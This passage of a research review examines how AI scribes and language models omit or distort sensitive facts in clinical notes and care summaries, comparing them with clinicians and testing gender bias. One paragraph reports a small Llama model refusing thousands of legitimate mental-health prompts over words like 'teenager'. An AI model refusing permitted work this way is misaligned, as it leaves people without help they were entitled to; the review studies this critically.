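| Both models, with a third to break ties | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, told to review leniently | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review confirmed every error that the full panel had confirmed, plus 889 more. Depending on the review, the same scribes made errors in about a quarter of their notes or in nearly all of them. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about what a note must contain, so neither figure is the true error rate.

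An ordinary clinician's standard may be closer to the lenient one. The two clinicians who checked the findings also saw, without knowing it, 13 possible errors that the panel had rated highly important but rejected, and they judged all 13 to be genuine. However, between them they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree with whatever they were shown.

The panel's strict review confirmed 32.2% of the possible errors in doses and measurements, but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. A reviewer can check a disputed dose against the transcript, but disputes about omissions are often about whether the fact belonged in the note. When Fox and colleagues had a model examine 40 of the rejected omissions, it classified 17 as immaterial, 9 as facts that a note of that kind did not require, and 10 as facts that appeared elsewhere in the note.

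A strict reviewer might accept "not required in a note of this kind" as a reason to leave violence at home out of a note about a painful knee, but not as a reason to leave out a drug dose. The test would then understate omissions of sensitive facts more than omissions of neutral ones, which could hide a real difference between them. This is speculative, but the strict standard clearly affected some kinds of error more than others. For text under the wrong heading, the share of errors confirmed rose from 4.3% with the strict panel to 88.5% with the lenient review. Applying the same standard to sensitive and neutral facts may therefore not be enough, and researchers should check whether any gap between them appears under both a strict and a lenient standard.

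Differences in review standards may also explain much of the disagreement between published audits. Fox and colleagues compared their results with three earlier studies. Biro and colleagues (2025) found that omissions made up 54% of one scribe's errors and 83% of another's. The share was 76.3% across five products in Anderson and colleagues (2025) and 86.3% for notes written by ChatGPT in Kernberg and colleagues (2024), but only 23.1% in the 2026 census.

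The census figure is low partly because the panel rejected so many omissions. One of the 12 searches looked specifically for omissions and produced 1,284 candidates, of which the panel confirmed 78. If it had confirmed them as often as it confirmed invented content (24.6%), there would have been about 316, and omissions would have been the most common type of error. Changing the reviewing model while keeping the same strict instruction moved the omission share from 22.3% to 33.9%. The products matter too, since the same reviewers assessed both scribes in the study by Biro and colleagues and found a difference of 29 percentage points.

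Omissions can make up a high share of a scribe's errors simply because it makes few errors of other kinds. If a scribe makes 10 omissions, its omission share is 83% with 2 other errors and 56% with 8, although a patient's disclosure is just as likely to be missing from its notes in both cases. The share of notes with an omission is more informative, and was 15.4% in the census under the strict standard.

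### Omissions sorted by part of the note

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) classified omissions in more detail, but by their place in the note rather than by topic. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, they recruited 50 doctors to compare 450 notes with transcripts of the consultations, sentence by sentence. The doctors marked a transcript sentence as an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

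The researchers found omissions in 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%. The percentage looks low because the total includes greetings, small talk and every question the doctor asked. On average, each note omitted 3.8 sentences. Reviewers rated 286 of the omissions as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. That is about two major omissions for every three notes. All the notes came from the same 25 consultations, which the researchers processed in 18 different ways.

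Of the major omissions, 55% concerned the patient's current problem, 35% the past medical, family and social history, and 10% the information and plan. Some of the 35% may be sensitive, because doctors usually record alcohol, drugs and living conditions in the social history. But that category also covers neutral facts, and one major omission from it was that a patient had no allergies. Another was that a patient with chest pain smoked two packs of cigarettes a day. Some people might consider that sensitive, but it mattered here because smoking raises the risk of a heart attack.

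Asgari and colleagues compared two prompts on the 25 consultations. The better prompt, which asked for a highly detailed note without "generalising terms" and for all important negative findings, reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 and minor ones from 114 to 74. Having a model break the transcript into separate facts before writing the note raised major omissions to 47. A model that writes only from a list of facts can't include anything missing from it, although such lists do help a judge find omissions.

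One of the templates had a heading for "Sensitive information", and another listed smoking, alcohol and drug use by name. The article doesn't report whether either template preserved more of these facts. Running the same consultations with and without such a heading would be a simple test of whether models omit sensitive facts because they aren't instructed to include them. But prompting may not be enough to make summaries reflect what matters personally to patients. In *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, giving models a few examples to follow produced only modest gains.

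*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarize existing records instead of conversations. The models turned doctors' notes on 100 emergency visits into discharge summaries. The notes had a median length of about 800 words, and GPT-4 reduced this to 235. Emergency medicine residents found that 47% of GPT-4's summaries and 50% of GPT-3.5's left out relevant information. Both models date from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

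The researchers sorted GPT-4's omissions by section and then by clinical type, such as examination findings (13 omissions), imaging (8) and symptoms (7). The omitted symptoms included watery diarrhea and a concern about an overdose of Tylenol (paracetamol). Sorting by topic would have separated these two, since diarrhea is neutral and the overdose concern may involve self-harm, although the reviewer's comment doesn't say whether the overdose was deliberate.

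A senior emergency physician scored every GPT-4 error for potential harm from 0 to 7. Only two omissions scored 4 or higher, one involving an alert to the stroke team and the other an eye pressure measurement, so the missing overdose concern must have scored 3 or lower. That low score may have been reasonable, since all the patients were well enough to be discharged. But if the overdose was deliberate, the next doctor would need to know about it even if it had done no physical damage.

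Omission counts also exclude some sensitive facts that models leave out. In one case, GPT-4 described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker. Williams and colleagues correctly classified this as an inaccuracy, but GPT-4 had apparently also omitted the history of drinking.

### Interviews about psychiatric symptoms

Models can report psychiatric content quite reliably when it is the subject of the task. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 373 people, most of them at high risk of psychosis. The interviewers asked about 15 kinds of experience, including suspiciousness, guilt and hearing voices. The researchers divided the transcripts by symptom, then had 11 open models rate the symptom in each segment and write a three-to-five-sentence summary with the supporting evidence.

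Two experts checked a random tenth of the summaries from the best model, Llama 3.3 70B. They judged that 93.3% fully represented the transcript. Minor omissions affected 1.0%. Moderate omissions affected 0.8%, or about four summaries if the sample was a tenth of all the segments. None omitted a safety concern (a risk to the person or to others).

This is good evidence against the idea that language models generally avoid psychiatric material. If anything, the models tended to overstate symptoms. In 2.7% of the summaries, the model made unsupported claims that affected the rating, usually that a symptom was distressing or interfered with daily life, phrases that came from the scoring guidance in the prompt. The experts also examined the 15 segments where the models' ratings were furthest from the researchers' and found that in about half of them, the models had treated an ordinary reaction,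 such as mistrust after a bad experience, as a symptom.

The results may not apply to a sensitive fact mentioned in passing. Each prompt named and defined a symptom and asked for evidence of it, and each segment was mostly about that symptom. In the knee consultation, by contrast, the violence is off topic and the instructions don't mention it. Substance use is a closer comparison because it wasn't one of the 15 symptoms, and one of the two examples of a moderate omission was substance use related to the start of a symptom. The other was an explanation that an experience was within the normal range, which is neutral or even reassuring. With so few cases, this isn't evidence of a pattern.

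Zhu and colleagues graded omissions by severity but did not count them by topic. They also don't say how many of the sampled segments raised a safety concern. If only 10 did, finding no omissions would be compatible with a true omission rate as high as 26%, compared with about 3% if 100 did.

### What doctors notice in everyday use

In the most relevant study that Fox and colleagues cite, Taylor and colleagues (2026) had physicians evaluate 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. Accidental omission was the most common concern, affecting 18% of the notes, and the physicians found bias in 1.1%. The 18% is probably an undercount, since a physician who has forgotten a remark won't notice that it is missing. It also covers all omissions, not just those of sensitive content.

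Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser that his AI scribe once recorded a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week as abstaining from alcohol. It also recorded a patient from Iran as being from Iraq. Haque attributed both errors to transcription and had not noticed any errors in summarizing. If he is right, the language model may have accurately summarized an incorrect transcript. Having two drinks a week is unlikely to be an embarrassing disclosure, but the same error in a heavy drinker's record could be dangerous.

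The input a language model receives can greatly affect what it omits. Menz and colleagues (2026) found that adding video almost eliminated omissions in simulated medication histories. Li often repeats key details back to patients so that the scribe is more likely to record them. This could help with sensitive facts too, but a doctor may be more willing to repeat a drug's name than to say aloud that a patient's partner hits her. If so, the transcript would include the drug several times and the sensitive fact only once.

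Scribes in everyday use also miss some conversations entirely. Li doesn't use one when asking for consent is likely to cause stress, such as with a patient in crisis. At Ogunyemi's clinic, about 1 in 20 patients decline. Ian Pun, a family physician in Toronto who built his own scribe, recalled two patients who refused to have it on while discussing highly sensitive topics. Anything they said then would be missing from the draft because the scribe was off, not because a language model omitted it.

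## AI-drafted notes compared with notes written by clinicians

AI scribes can miss mental health details, as the Ontario audit found, but so can doctors.

### Psychiatric symptoms in 20,302 checkup notes

In Massachusetts, notes written with AI scribes contained more about psychiatric symptoms than other notes. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) matched each of 5,076 annual checkups at which the doctor used an AI scribe with three others: one with a human scribe, one from the same period with no scribe, and one from the previous year with no scribe. The matched patients were alike in age, sex, race and whether they had an earlier diagnosis of depression. Average scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, were 1.2 in all four groups.

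The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read each note and score the patient's symptoms from 0 (none) to 10 (extremely severe) in six domains: negative emotion, reward and motivation (including substance use), thinking, social functioning, arousal, and movement. The AI-scribed notes had the highest average score in all six.

| Type of visit | Average note length (characters) | Negative emotion score | Reward and motivation score | Depression code entered | Any depression-related action |
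|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | 13,629 | 2.05 | 3.14 | 9% | 14% |
| Human scribe | 16,252 | 1.79 | 2.74 | 12% | 17% |
| No scribe, same period | 7,932 | 1.57 | 2.34 | 12% | 17% |
| No scribe, previous year | 7,489 | 1.55 | 2.29 | 11% | 16% |

Length may explain much of the difference between the AI-scribed and unscribed notes, since longer notes have more room for symptoms. But the human-scribed notes were longer than the AI-scribed ones and scored lower, so length can't explain that difference.

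This is decent evidence against the claim that AI scribes generally avoid mental health. But Castro and colleagues had no recordings of the visits, so they couldn't check the notes against what patients said. A doctor who doesn't have to type may ask more about mood. In a hypothetical case, patients mention four symptoms to a doctor who types, and the doctor records three. With an AI scribe, they mention eight, and the scribe records five. The AI-scribed note contains more symptoms but omits 38% of those mentioned, compared with 25% for the doctor's note. The higher scores could also partly reflect symptoms that nobody mentioned, since AI scribes sometimes add them.

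The scores are also too broad to detect a single missing disclosure. Only 5% of the patients had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, the usual threshold for moderate depression, so most of what GPT-4o scored was mild. The largest difference between AI-scribed and human-scribed notes was in movement (2.33 vs. 1.77), where GPT-4o may have counted ordinary aches and stiffness. The difference for negative emotion was about half as large. AI scribes might be adding more physical detail than emotional detail, although a point on one scale may not equal a point on another.

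Despite the fuller notes, doctors with AI scribes were less likely to diagnose depression, prescribe an antidepressant or refer the patient to a mental health service. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, including earlier depression, the odds of at least one of these actions were 17% lower than at unscribed visits in the same period (odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). The odds at visits with human scribes were not clearly different from those at unscribed visits (0.97, 0.85 to 1.11). Castro and colleagues suggest that automation may make doctors less active, much as autopilot eroded pilots' skills.

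However, most of the gap seems to come from diagnosis codes. Doctors entered a depression code at 447 of the AI-scribed visits and 604 of the unscribed ones. They made almost the same number of referrals (151 and 150), and the difference in antidepressant prescriptions (275 and 317) was not statistically significant. One untested explanation is that doctors may feel less need to add a code when they have a long narrative in front of them. Depression would then be more visible in the text of these records and less visible in the fields that software searches.

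The groups may also have differed in ways the matching missed. Castro and colleagues identified AI-scribed visits by a statement in the note that the patient had consented. If patients with sensitive problems declined more often, their visits could appear only in the other groups, and AI-scribed visits would look less likely to involve treatment for depression. The researchers also had no data on individual clinicians, and those who adopt AI scribes may practice differently.

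AI scribes and clinicians can be compared more directly when they work from the same recordings. The Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US veterans, gave the same recordings to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. According to *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*, a trade press article, the clinicians' notes were consistently better. That result concerns overall quality, so it doesn't show whether the scribes had particular trouble with sensitive facts.

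### Stigmatizing words before and after editing

When clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, edited AI-drafted notes before signing them, they added more stigmatizing terms than they removed. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, searched 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes, and the finished versions of the same sections, for 251 stigmatizing terms. They found at least one in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the finished sections. Clinicians removed 4,014 terms and added 7,253.

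These percentages greatly overstate how often the notes contained stigmatizing language. The most common matches in the drafts were "control" (6,935) and "believes" (3,440), together 52% of the total. "Control" can be neutral, as when a note says a patient's blood pressure is under good control. The list also includes "failure", as in heart failure, and "non-alcoholic", which is part of the name of a liver disease. "Substance abuse" appeared only 41 times in the drafts and 45 times in the finished sections.

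About three quarters of the net increase comes from two words. "States" rose from 360 mentions to 1,674, and "apparently" from at most 38 to 1,148. Doctors often use these words to report what a patient said without vouching for it. "States" can be neutral, but "apparently" may suggest that the doctor doubts the patient.

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, found a similar pattern in hedges, or words that express uncertainty. In the sentences they reworded, Irvine clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. Their most common substitution was replacing "likely" with "possibly". In earlier interviews, clinicians had described phrases such as "low suspicion" as a form of legal protection. A vague statement in a finished note may therefore have come from the doctor rather than the AI scribe.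 The hedging data cover every kind of content, though, so they don't show whether doctors are especially vague about sensitive facts.

Neither analysis measures how many facts the notes kept. Clinicians added the word "alcoholic" 90 times and removed it 26 times. Some of those additions may have recorded a history of drinking that the draft lacked, while others may have labeled drinking that the draft already described. The list of stigmatizing terms also includes "abuse", whether the word refers to a patient's drug misuse or to a partner's violence. A scribe's draft would therefore count as containing stigmatizing language if it said that the woman in the knee consultation had disclosed abuse, but not if it left the disclosure out.

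### How removing the words can remove facts

Stigmatizing wording in medical records affects language models as well as people, which is another reason to remove it. In *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), clinical experts wrote neutral descriptions of patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The researchers then replaced up to 21 phrases in each description with versions that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, but kept vital signs and test results the same. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment options for each patient. For a patient with obesity and knee pain, the options ranged from continuing the current plan to ordering an MRI and referring the patient to a surgeon.

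A single stigmatizing sentence shifted the models toward recommending less care, and the effect grew with each added sentence. Expressions of doubt, such as writing that a patient "is insisting" on a pain score of 10, had the largest effect on treatment. A doctor who adds "apparently" to a patient's account might therefore influence a model that reads the record later, although Huang and colleagues didn't test that word separately.

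They also had models rewrite the notes in neutral language, with instructions to keep all the clinical information, before choosing a treatment. This worked less well than letting the models reason at greater length, and neither method eliminated the effect. The researchers reported how the rewriting changed treatment decisions but not how many facts the models kept.

In one of the researchers' examples, a patient "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" in the stigmatizing version and "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" in the neutral one. The neutral sentence is kinder, but it changes "frequently" to "sometimes" and leaves out that he runs out early, which could put him at risk of withdrawal. A model that rewrote the first sentence as the second would remove clinical information along with the blame. "Often takes more oxycodone than prescribed and runs out early"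 would remove the blame and keep the information. The example also suggests that the two sets of notes in the experiment differed slightly in content as well as wording.

Deleting a judgmental phrase without replacing it can mislead the next clinician. *Impact of Electronic Health Records on Information Practices in Mental Health Contexts*, a review, describes a study of how clinicians look for information in records. When a record doesn't mention that a patient has failed to follow treatment, clinicians may assume the patient has followed it. If a model deletes "noncompliant with his diuretics" because the word is judgmental, the next doctor might conclude that the drug isn't working and raise the dose, when the real problem is that the patient can't get to the pharmacy.

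### What clinicians omit without AI

Clinicians' own notes leave out a great deal. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024), reviewers compared transcripts of 49 visits by US veterans with the notes that 11 clinicians wrote without scribes. The table shows the share of notes that included the issues raised in the visit.

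| Who raised the issue | Psychosocial issues | Biomedical issues |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 45% | 31% |
| Clinician | 92% | 49% |

If anything, clinicians omitted biomedical issues more often than psychosocial ones. But the percentages are shares of notes, not of individual facts, and a note seems to have failed if it left out any part of what the patient or clinician had raised. Visits probably included more biomedical issues, which would give clinicians more chances to miss one. The "psychosocial" category is also much broader than stigmatized conditions, since it includes matters such as not having enough food.

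The difference between issues raised by patients and those raised by clinicians is more striking. In the knee consultation, the doctor asks about alcohol, while the patient brings up the violence herself. Based on these figures, a human doctor would also be more likely to record the drinking than the violence.

Clinicians sometimes leave partner violence out of the chart even when the patient has reported it in writing. In *How and why community hospital clinicians document a positive screen* (Gerber, Leiter and colleagues, 2005), patients answered three questions about abuse in the waiting room, and staff gave the answers to the clinician. Of the 90 charts of patients who reported violence by a partner, 28% did not mention it. Only 10% had a detailed history, a referral and a safety plan. In a later survey at the same clinics, 93% of clinicians were confident about managing depression but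 only 68% about managing partner violence, which may partly explain the omissions. Some patients may also have asked clinicians not to record the violence. Matching these clinicians would be a low standard for an AI scribe, since it would only have to record 72% of such disclosures.

Records of drinking and drug use are also often incomplete. *Missed opportunities*, a study of hospital patients, compared physicians' records with questionnaires and drug tests whose results the physicians hadn't seen. About four in ten patients who drank more than low-risk guidelines allow had records stating how much and how often they drank. A third of patients who tested positive for an illicit drug had records stating which drug they used and how often. Many of these gaps may exist because nobody asked, so the physicians didn't necessarily leave out something a patient said.

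Other research suggests that doctors also leave out problems they know about. *Information standards for recording alcohol use in electronic health records* cites a pooled analysis in which family doctors identified 42% of patients with alcohol disorders but correctly recorded the disorder in only 27% of records. The review of mental health records cites a study in which 45 of 110 US veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder had no record of the diagnosis. None of this research compared sensitive facts with equally important neutral ones, so it doesn't show that doctors omit sensitive facts more often.

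### When patients can read their notes

Some clinicians leave out facts because the facts are sensitive, particularly when patients can read the record. *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* (Meier-Diedrich, Blease and colleagues, 2025) studied 876 notes from before and after three German psychiatric clinics gave patients access to them. Raters scored the wording from 1 (feature absent) to 3 (feature present). The average score fell from 1.60 to 1.21 for demeaning language and from 1.32 to 1.10 for stigmatizing language.

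The researchers also interviewed ten clinicians, some of whom had changed more than the wording of their notes. Some considered leaving out violence or abuse, but would describe a relapse or sexual dysfunction openly but carefully. A few deliberately left out certain topics, such as suicidality or worries about how treatment would go. One psychologist referred to the most private disclosures only with "a broad term", and had already done so before patients could read the notes. Yet all ten said the content of their notes had stayed the same, at least to some degree.

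The raters scored language but did not count facts, so it isn't clear how much information was lost. The clinicians wrote a standard note in the clinic's system, then copied or adapted it for the patient portal, so a fact missing from the patient's version could still be in the clinic's.

Surveys suggest that clinicians commonly write more cautiously when patients can read their notes. According to *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?*, 69% of US mental health clinicians in one survey said they included less detail for this reason. In Sweden, 22% of mental health clinicians and 67% of oncologists said they wrote less candidly. The figure for oncologists suggests that fear of distressing patients may matter at least as much as stigma, though the surveys are small and rely on self-reports.

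A model that summarizes clinicians' notes can't restore what the clinicians left out, and a model trained on those notes might learn to leave out similar things. An evaluation that uses the notes as references could also penalize an AI scribe for accurately recording a disclosure of abuse.

### Disclosures that patients never make

Patients may also say less when an AI scribe is recording. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who had experience with AI scribes. Of these, 35.0% said a scribe would make them more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illicit activity. For routine physical examinations, 63.1% said a scribe would not change their behavior.

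These figures come from what patients said they would do, and the sample was young and well educated. The baseline is also unclear. Up to 36.9% might behave differently even at a routine examination, but the article doesn't say whether they would censor themselves or change in some other way, and the researchers didn't ask how much patients hold back from a doctor who types. The range from mental health to illicit activity is still informative. Legal worries may explain the highest figure, since 77.7% of patients wanted to know whether discussing illegal activity on a recording carried legal risks.

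Patients' consent to an AI scribe also depends on how the doctor describes it. When Lawrence and colleagues gave patients a brief description, 81.6% consented, but only 55.3% did when given details of the AI features, data storage and the companies involved.

In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), 7 of 17 family doctors in the Toronto area described patients who seemed to disclose less because of the AI scribe. One patient wanted the scribe off while he discussed a very sensitive issue, even after his doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the patient didn't want anyone else to write a note about him. Another doctor, like the emergency physician Henry Li, often doesn't bring up the scribe at very sensitive appointments.

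However, a doctor in the same study said that mental health patients felt more heard now that she wasn't typing, which could encourage them to disclose more. More disclosure would fit the higher symptom scores in Massachusetts. Scribes may make some patients more open and others more guarded, and no one has measured which effect is larger.

AI scribes can also miss sensitive content because doctors don't say it during the visit. One of the Toronto doctors waits until the patient has left, then types an instruction to add that the patient has "very significant health anxiety". Similar additions may account for some of the stigmatizing terms in the finished notes at Irvine. Doctors and patients who know each other well also leave a lot unsaid. One AI-drafted note omitted a patient's metastatic cancer because she and her doctor had discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure without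 naming the disease. A long-known addiction or a history of abuse could be left out in the same way.

### Details that people want left out

Some omissions protect the patient. In *Juggling confidentiality and safety*, Drinkwater, Stanley and colleagues (2017) asked 54 family doctors and practice nurses in England how they would record a disclosure by Sarah, a fictional mother of three whose partner had punched her. One doctor would title the entry "domestic violence", while another would title it "depression" and describe the violence in the text underneath. Some clinicians used code words, such as "marital problems ???", and others emailed colleagues instead of recording the violence.

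Some clinicians worried that a controlling partner might get hold of a patient's login or see her record on a screen. One doctor said he would respect a woman's wish not to have domestic violence recorded, but could override it if her children were affected. About half the clinicians thought the violence should also go in the children's records, so that anyone treating the children would know about it. A violent parent may be able to see those records as well.

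A language model that summarizes such a record could easily make either of two mistakes. If it repeats "marital problems ???", a colleague who doesn't know the code will miss the violence. If it writes "domestic violence" instead, in a summary that the partner can read, it could put the woman in danger.

AI scribes also record remarks about other people. A doctor in Toronto described a man who mentioned that his wife's leg hurt, and the scribe put the leg pain in his note. If he had mentioned her drinking instead, the doctor would usually be right to delete it. But a scribe that routinely omitted remarks about relatives could also leave out a violent partner whom a patient mentions during a knee consultation, and that remark concerns the patient's own safety.

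## Whether omission depends on who is being described

Whether a summary keeps a sensitive detail may also depend on who is being described. Suppose a social worker writes this (invented) note: "Mrs Smith is 84 and lives alone. She has fallen twice since May and takes medication for depression." A researcher makes a second copy about "Mr Smith", changes "she" to "he", and has a model summarize both. If the man's summary mentions depression and the woman's mentions only "some health needs", the difference can't be explained by the facts, which are the same in both notes.

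One such pair proves little, since two summaries of the same note can differ just as much. A counterfactual test therefore compares many summaries. Rickman uses a formal standard from Kusner and colleagues, under which a system is fair to a person if changing only the person's gender would leave the probability of every output the same. For a summarizer, that means:

P(summary | note about a woman) = P(summary | same note about a man), for every possible summary

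Nobody can check every possible summary, so researchers compare particular features, such as how often the summaries mention depression.

Even a consistent procedure can mislead, because almost any change in wording affects what a model writes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had the model DeepSeek-R1 answer 919 exam questions about patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. When they used a similar baseline to reanalyze an earlier study of treatment decisions, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage decisions, uses a different baseline. It swaps names within the same gender and race, for example by changing "Keisha" to "Aaliyah".

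A baseline matters less when the differences all favor the same group. Paraphrasing alone should make a model omit depression from men's summaries about as often as from women's, so a consistent difference against one gender is better evidence of bias than a high rate of change. Yang and colleagues found a consistent gender difference when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

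However, a counterfactual test can't detect omissions that affect everyone equally. Suppose two models summarize notes that all mention depression (the rates are invented):

| Model | Summaries of women that omit the depression | Summaries of men that omit the depression |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% |
| B | 10% | 5% |

Model A passes the test and model B fails, although model B is much better at keeping the depression for both genders.

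### Care records with the gender swapped

Rickman's study of older people in London is the most detailed test of this kind on real care records. It used descriptions of people's needs, each 200 to 500 words long, that social workers wrote between 2010 and 2020. Llama 3 corrected the spelling in each text, then wrote a version with the gender swapped. Rickman discarded any pair that differed in the number of sentences or, excluding gendered words, the number of words per sentence. This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

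Four models summarized both versions: Llama 3 and Gemma from 2024, and Meta's BART and Google's T5 from 2019. Each used six maximum lengths, producing 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), the announcement from Rickman's employer, the London School of Economics (LSE), gives 29,616 as the number of pairs, but that is the number of individual summaries.

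Rickman compared the summaries' sentiment (how positive or negative they sounded), the number of words on particular themes, and the frequency of individual words. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender difference on any of these measures, while Gemma's summaries differed by gender on all three. The table shows the theme counts.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
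|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language (e.g. "rude") | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used 4.7% more words about physical health and 8.1% more about mental health when summarizing men's cases than women's. The mental health gap is about one extra word in every 14 summaries. This average difference is small, but it could matter a lot to a woman whose summary loses its only mention of depression.

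The gender gap was larger for mental health (8.1%) than for physical health (4.7%), as it would be if Gemma were especially likely to leave out women's mental health problems, but the difference could easily be chance. The data are therefore better evidence that Gemma included less about women's health in general than that it selectively omitted sensitive facts about women.

The tests on themes also treat every word as a separate observation, even though many words come from summaries of the same record, so they probably overstate how certain the differences are. The sentiment analysis allowed for this and still found a difference. On one measure, the share of sentences that sounded positive was about 4 percentage points higher for women. On another, which runs from 0 to 1, the difference was only 0.007. When Rickman repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the records, the difference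 was significant in all of them on the first measure and in 962 on the second. But the correlation between the two measures was only 0.09, so it is hard to say what either one measures.

Gemma used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. It used "complex", often in the phrase "complex medical history", 167 times for men and 105 times for women. Summaries about women more often described the document instead of the person, with openings such as "The text describes". They also used "despite" more often (753 times, compared with 478 for men), typically to say that a woman was managing well despite her impairments.

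In one pair, Gemma wrote that the man "was treated for delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications" after a fall. In another pair, which involved a more sensitive fact, the man's summary said he was receiving care under the Mental Health Act, the law that allows compulsory psychiatric treatment in England. The woman's said that a specialist nurse managed her care needs.

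Neither pair proves that gender caused the difference, because Rickman chose these examples to illustrate the pattern and a second run might have produced different summaries. The man's summary also wasn't always more informative. In another pair, Gemma called the man "a disabled individual" and the woman "a wheelchair user", which gives a social worker more information.

If a diagnosis appears only in the man's summary, the model could have omitted it from the woman's or invented it in the man's. Rickman searched all 29,616 summaries for cases where any of 54 medical terms appeared in the summary but not in the original text, and found only 18. This is strong evidence that Gemma was leaving diagnoses out of women's summaries rather than adding them to men's.

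Similar theme totals can hide differences in individual words. BART's summaries contained similar numbers of mental health words for women (1,608) and men (1,704), but they used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men, and "anxious" once for women and 30 times for men. Llama 3 had no significant differences in individual words either, which makes its result more convincing.

### Whether other models do the same

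Google said its teams would examine the findings. According to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*, the company also noted that the study tested the first generation of Gemma, when the third was current. Google's newer models may therefore not behave in the same way. This doesn't rule out similar omissions in the tools social workers use, because LSE reported that over half of England's local authorities used language models to support social workers and that it was unclear which models they had chosen.

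Rickman released the code and about 400 synthetic care notes, which other researchers could use to test newer models. On the synthetic notes, Gemma again showed gender differences and Llama 3 did not. So far, the evidence on other models comes from different kinds of text.

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, found almost no bias in summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They used 70 requests, such as applications for a loan, a visa or a transplant, each with points for and against. They varied the applicant's age, gender and background, in English and Dutch, to create 176,400 prompts. After removing words that revealed the applicant's identity from the summaries, they had the models decide from each summary whether to approve the request. If the summaries had left out favorable points more often for one group, that group should have been approved less often. The only significant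 difference concerned age in GPT-3.5's English summaries, which Huijzer and Chen acknowledge may be due to chance.

The same models were biased when they made decisions from the full requests, generally favoring women, younger people and African Americans. A model's biased decisions are therefore poor evidence that its summaries are biased. But the requests averaged only 120 words, so the models didn't have to leave out much, and an omission that doesn't affect the decision won't show up in approval rates. The summaries also tended to be more neutral in tone than the requests, which doesn't count as bias in a counterfactual test if it happens to every group equally.

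*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested how eight models summarized news articles when the gender of the people described was varied. Each model got a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is fairest, that combined gender differences in what the summaries included and what they invented. GPT-4.1 scored 0.30 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.43, both lower than a very small Llama model (0.75). This is some evidence that more capable models don't necessarily summarize more fairly. However, the researchers rescaled the scores, so they don't show how large the differences in the summaries were, and results from news articles may not apply to summaries of what patients tell their doctors.

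Refusals can also depend on who is being described. The same small Llama model refused more than 6,200 prompts in one of Mekky and colleagues' mental health tests, blocking legitimate prompts that contained words such as "minor" and "teenager". The task was to classify messages, not summarize them, but a summarizer that behaved this way would produce no summary for some teenagers. A study that counted only completed summaries would miss the problem.

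### Summaries of life stories

In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) studied interviews in which 154 Black and white Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. These interviews are much more personal than care records, which are usually matter-of-fact even about illness. The collection covers subjects such as sexual violence, family trauma and addiction, along with falling in love and finding joy. Three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B) summarized each person's chapters five times. The chapters averaged about 3,500 words. The prompt asked for five to seven sentences on how the person finds meaning in life, plus a list of core values.

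The researchers first measured how the emotional and social content of each summary differed from the interview. They scored both by counting words in particular categories, among other methods, and calculated the relative change:

2 × (summary score − interview score) / (|summary score| + |interview score|)

For example, if 2% of the words in an interview and 3% of the words in its summaries concern family, the change is 2 × (3 − 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.4. They then compared the average change for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The four groups told different stories, so this is not a counterfactual test. Comparing each summary with its own interview helps, but a model could still change one group's stories more because of their content.

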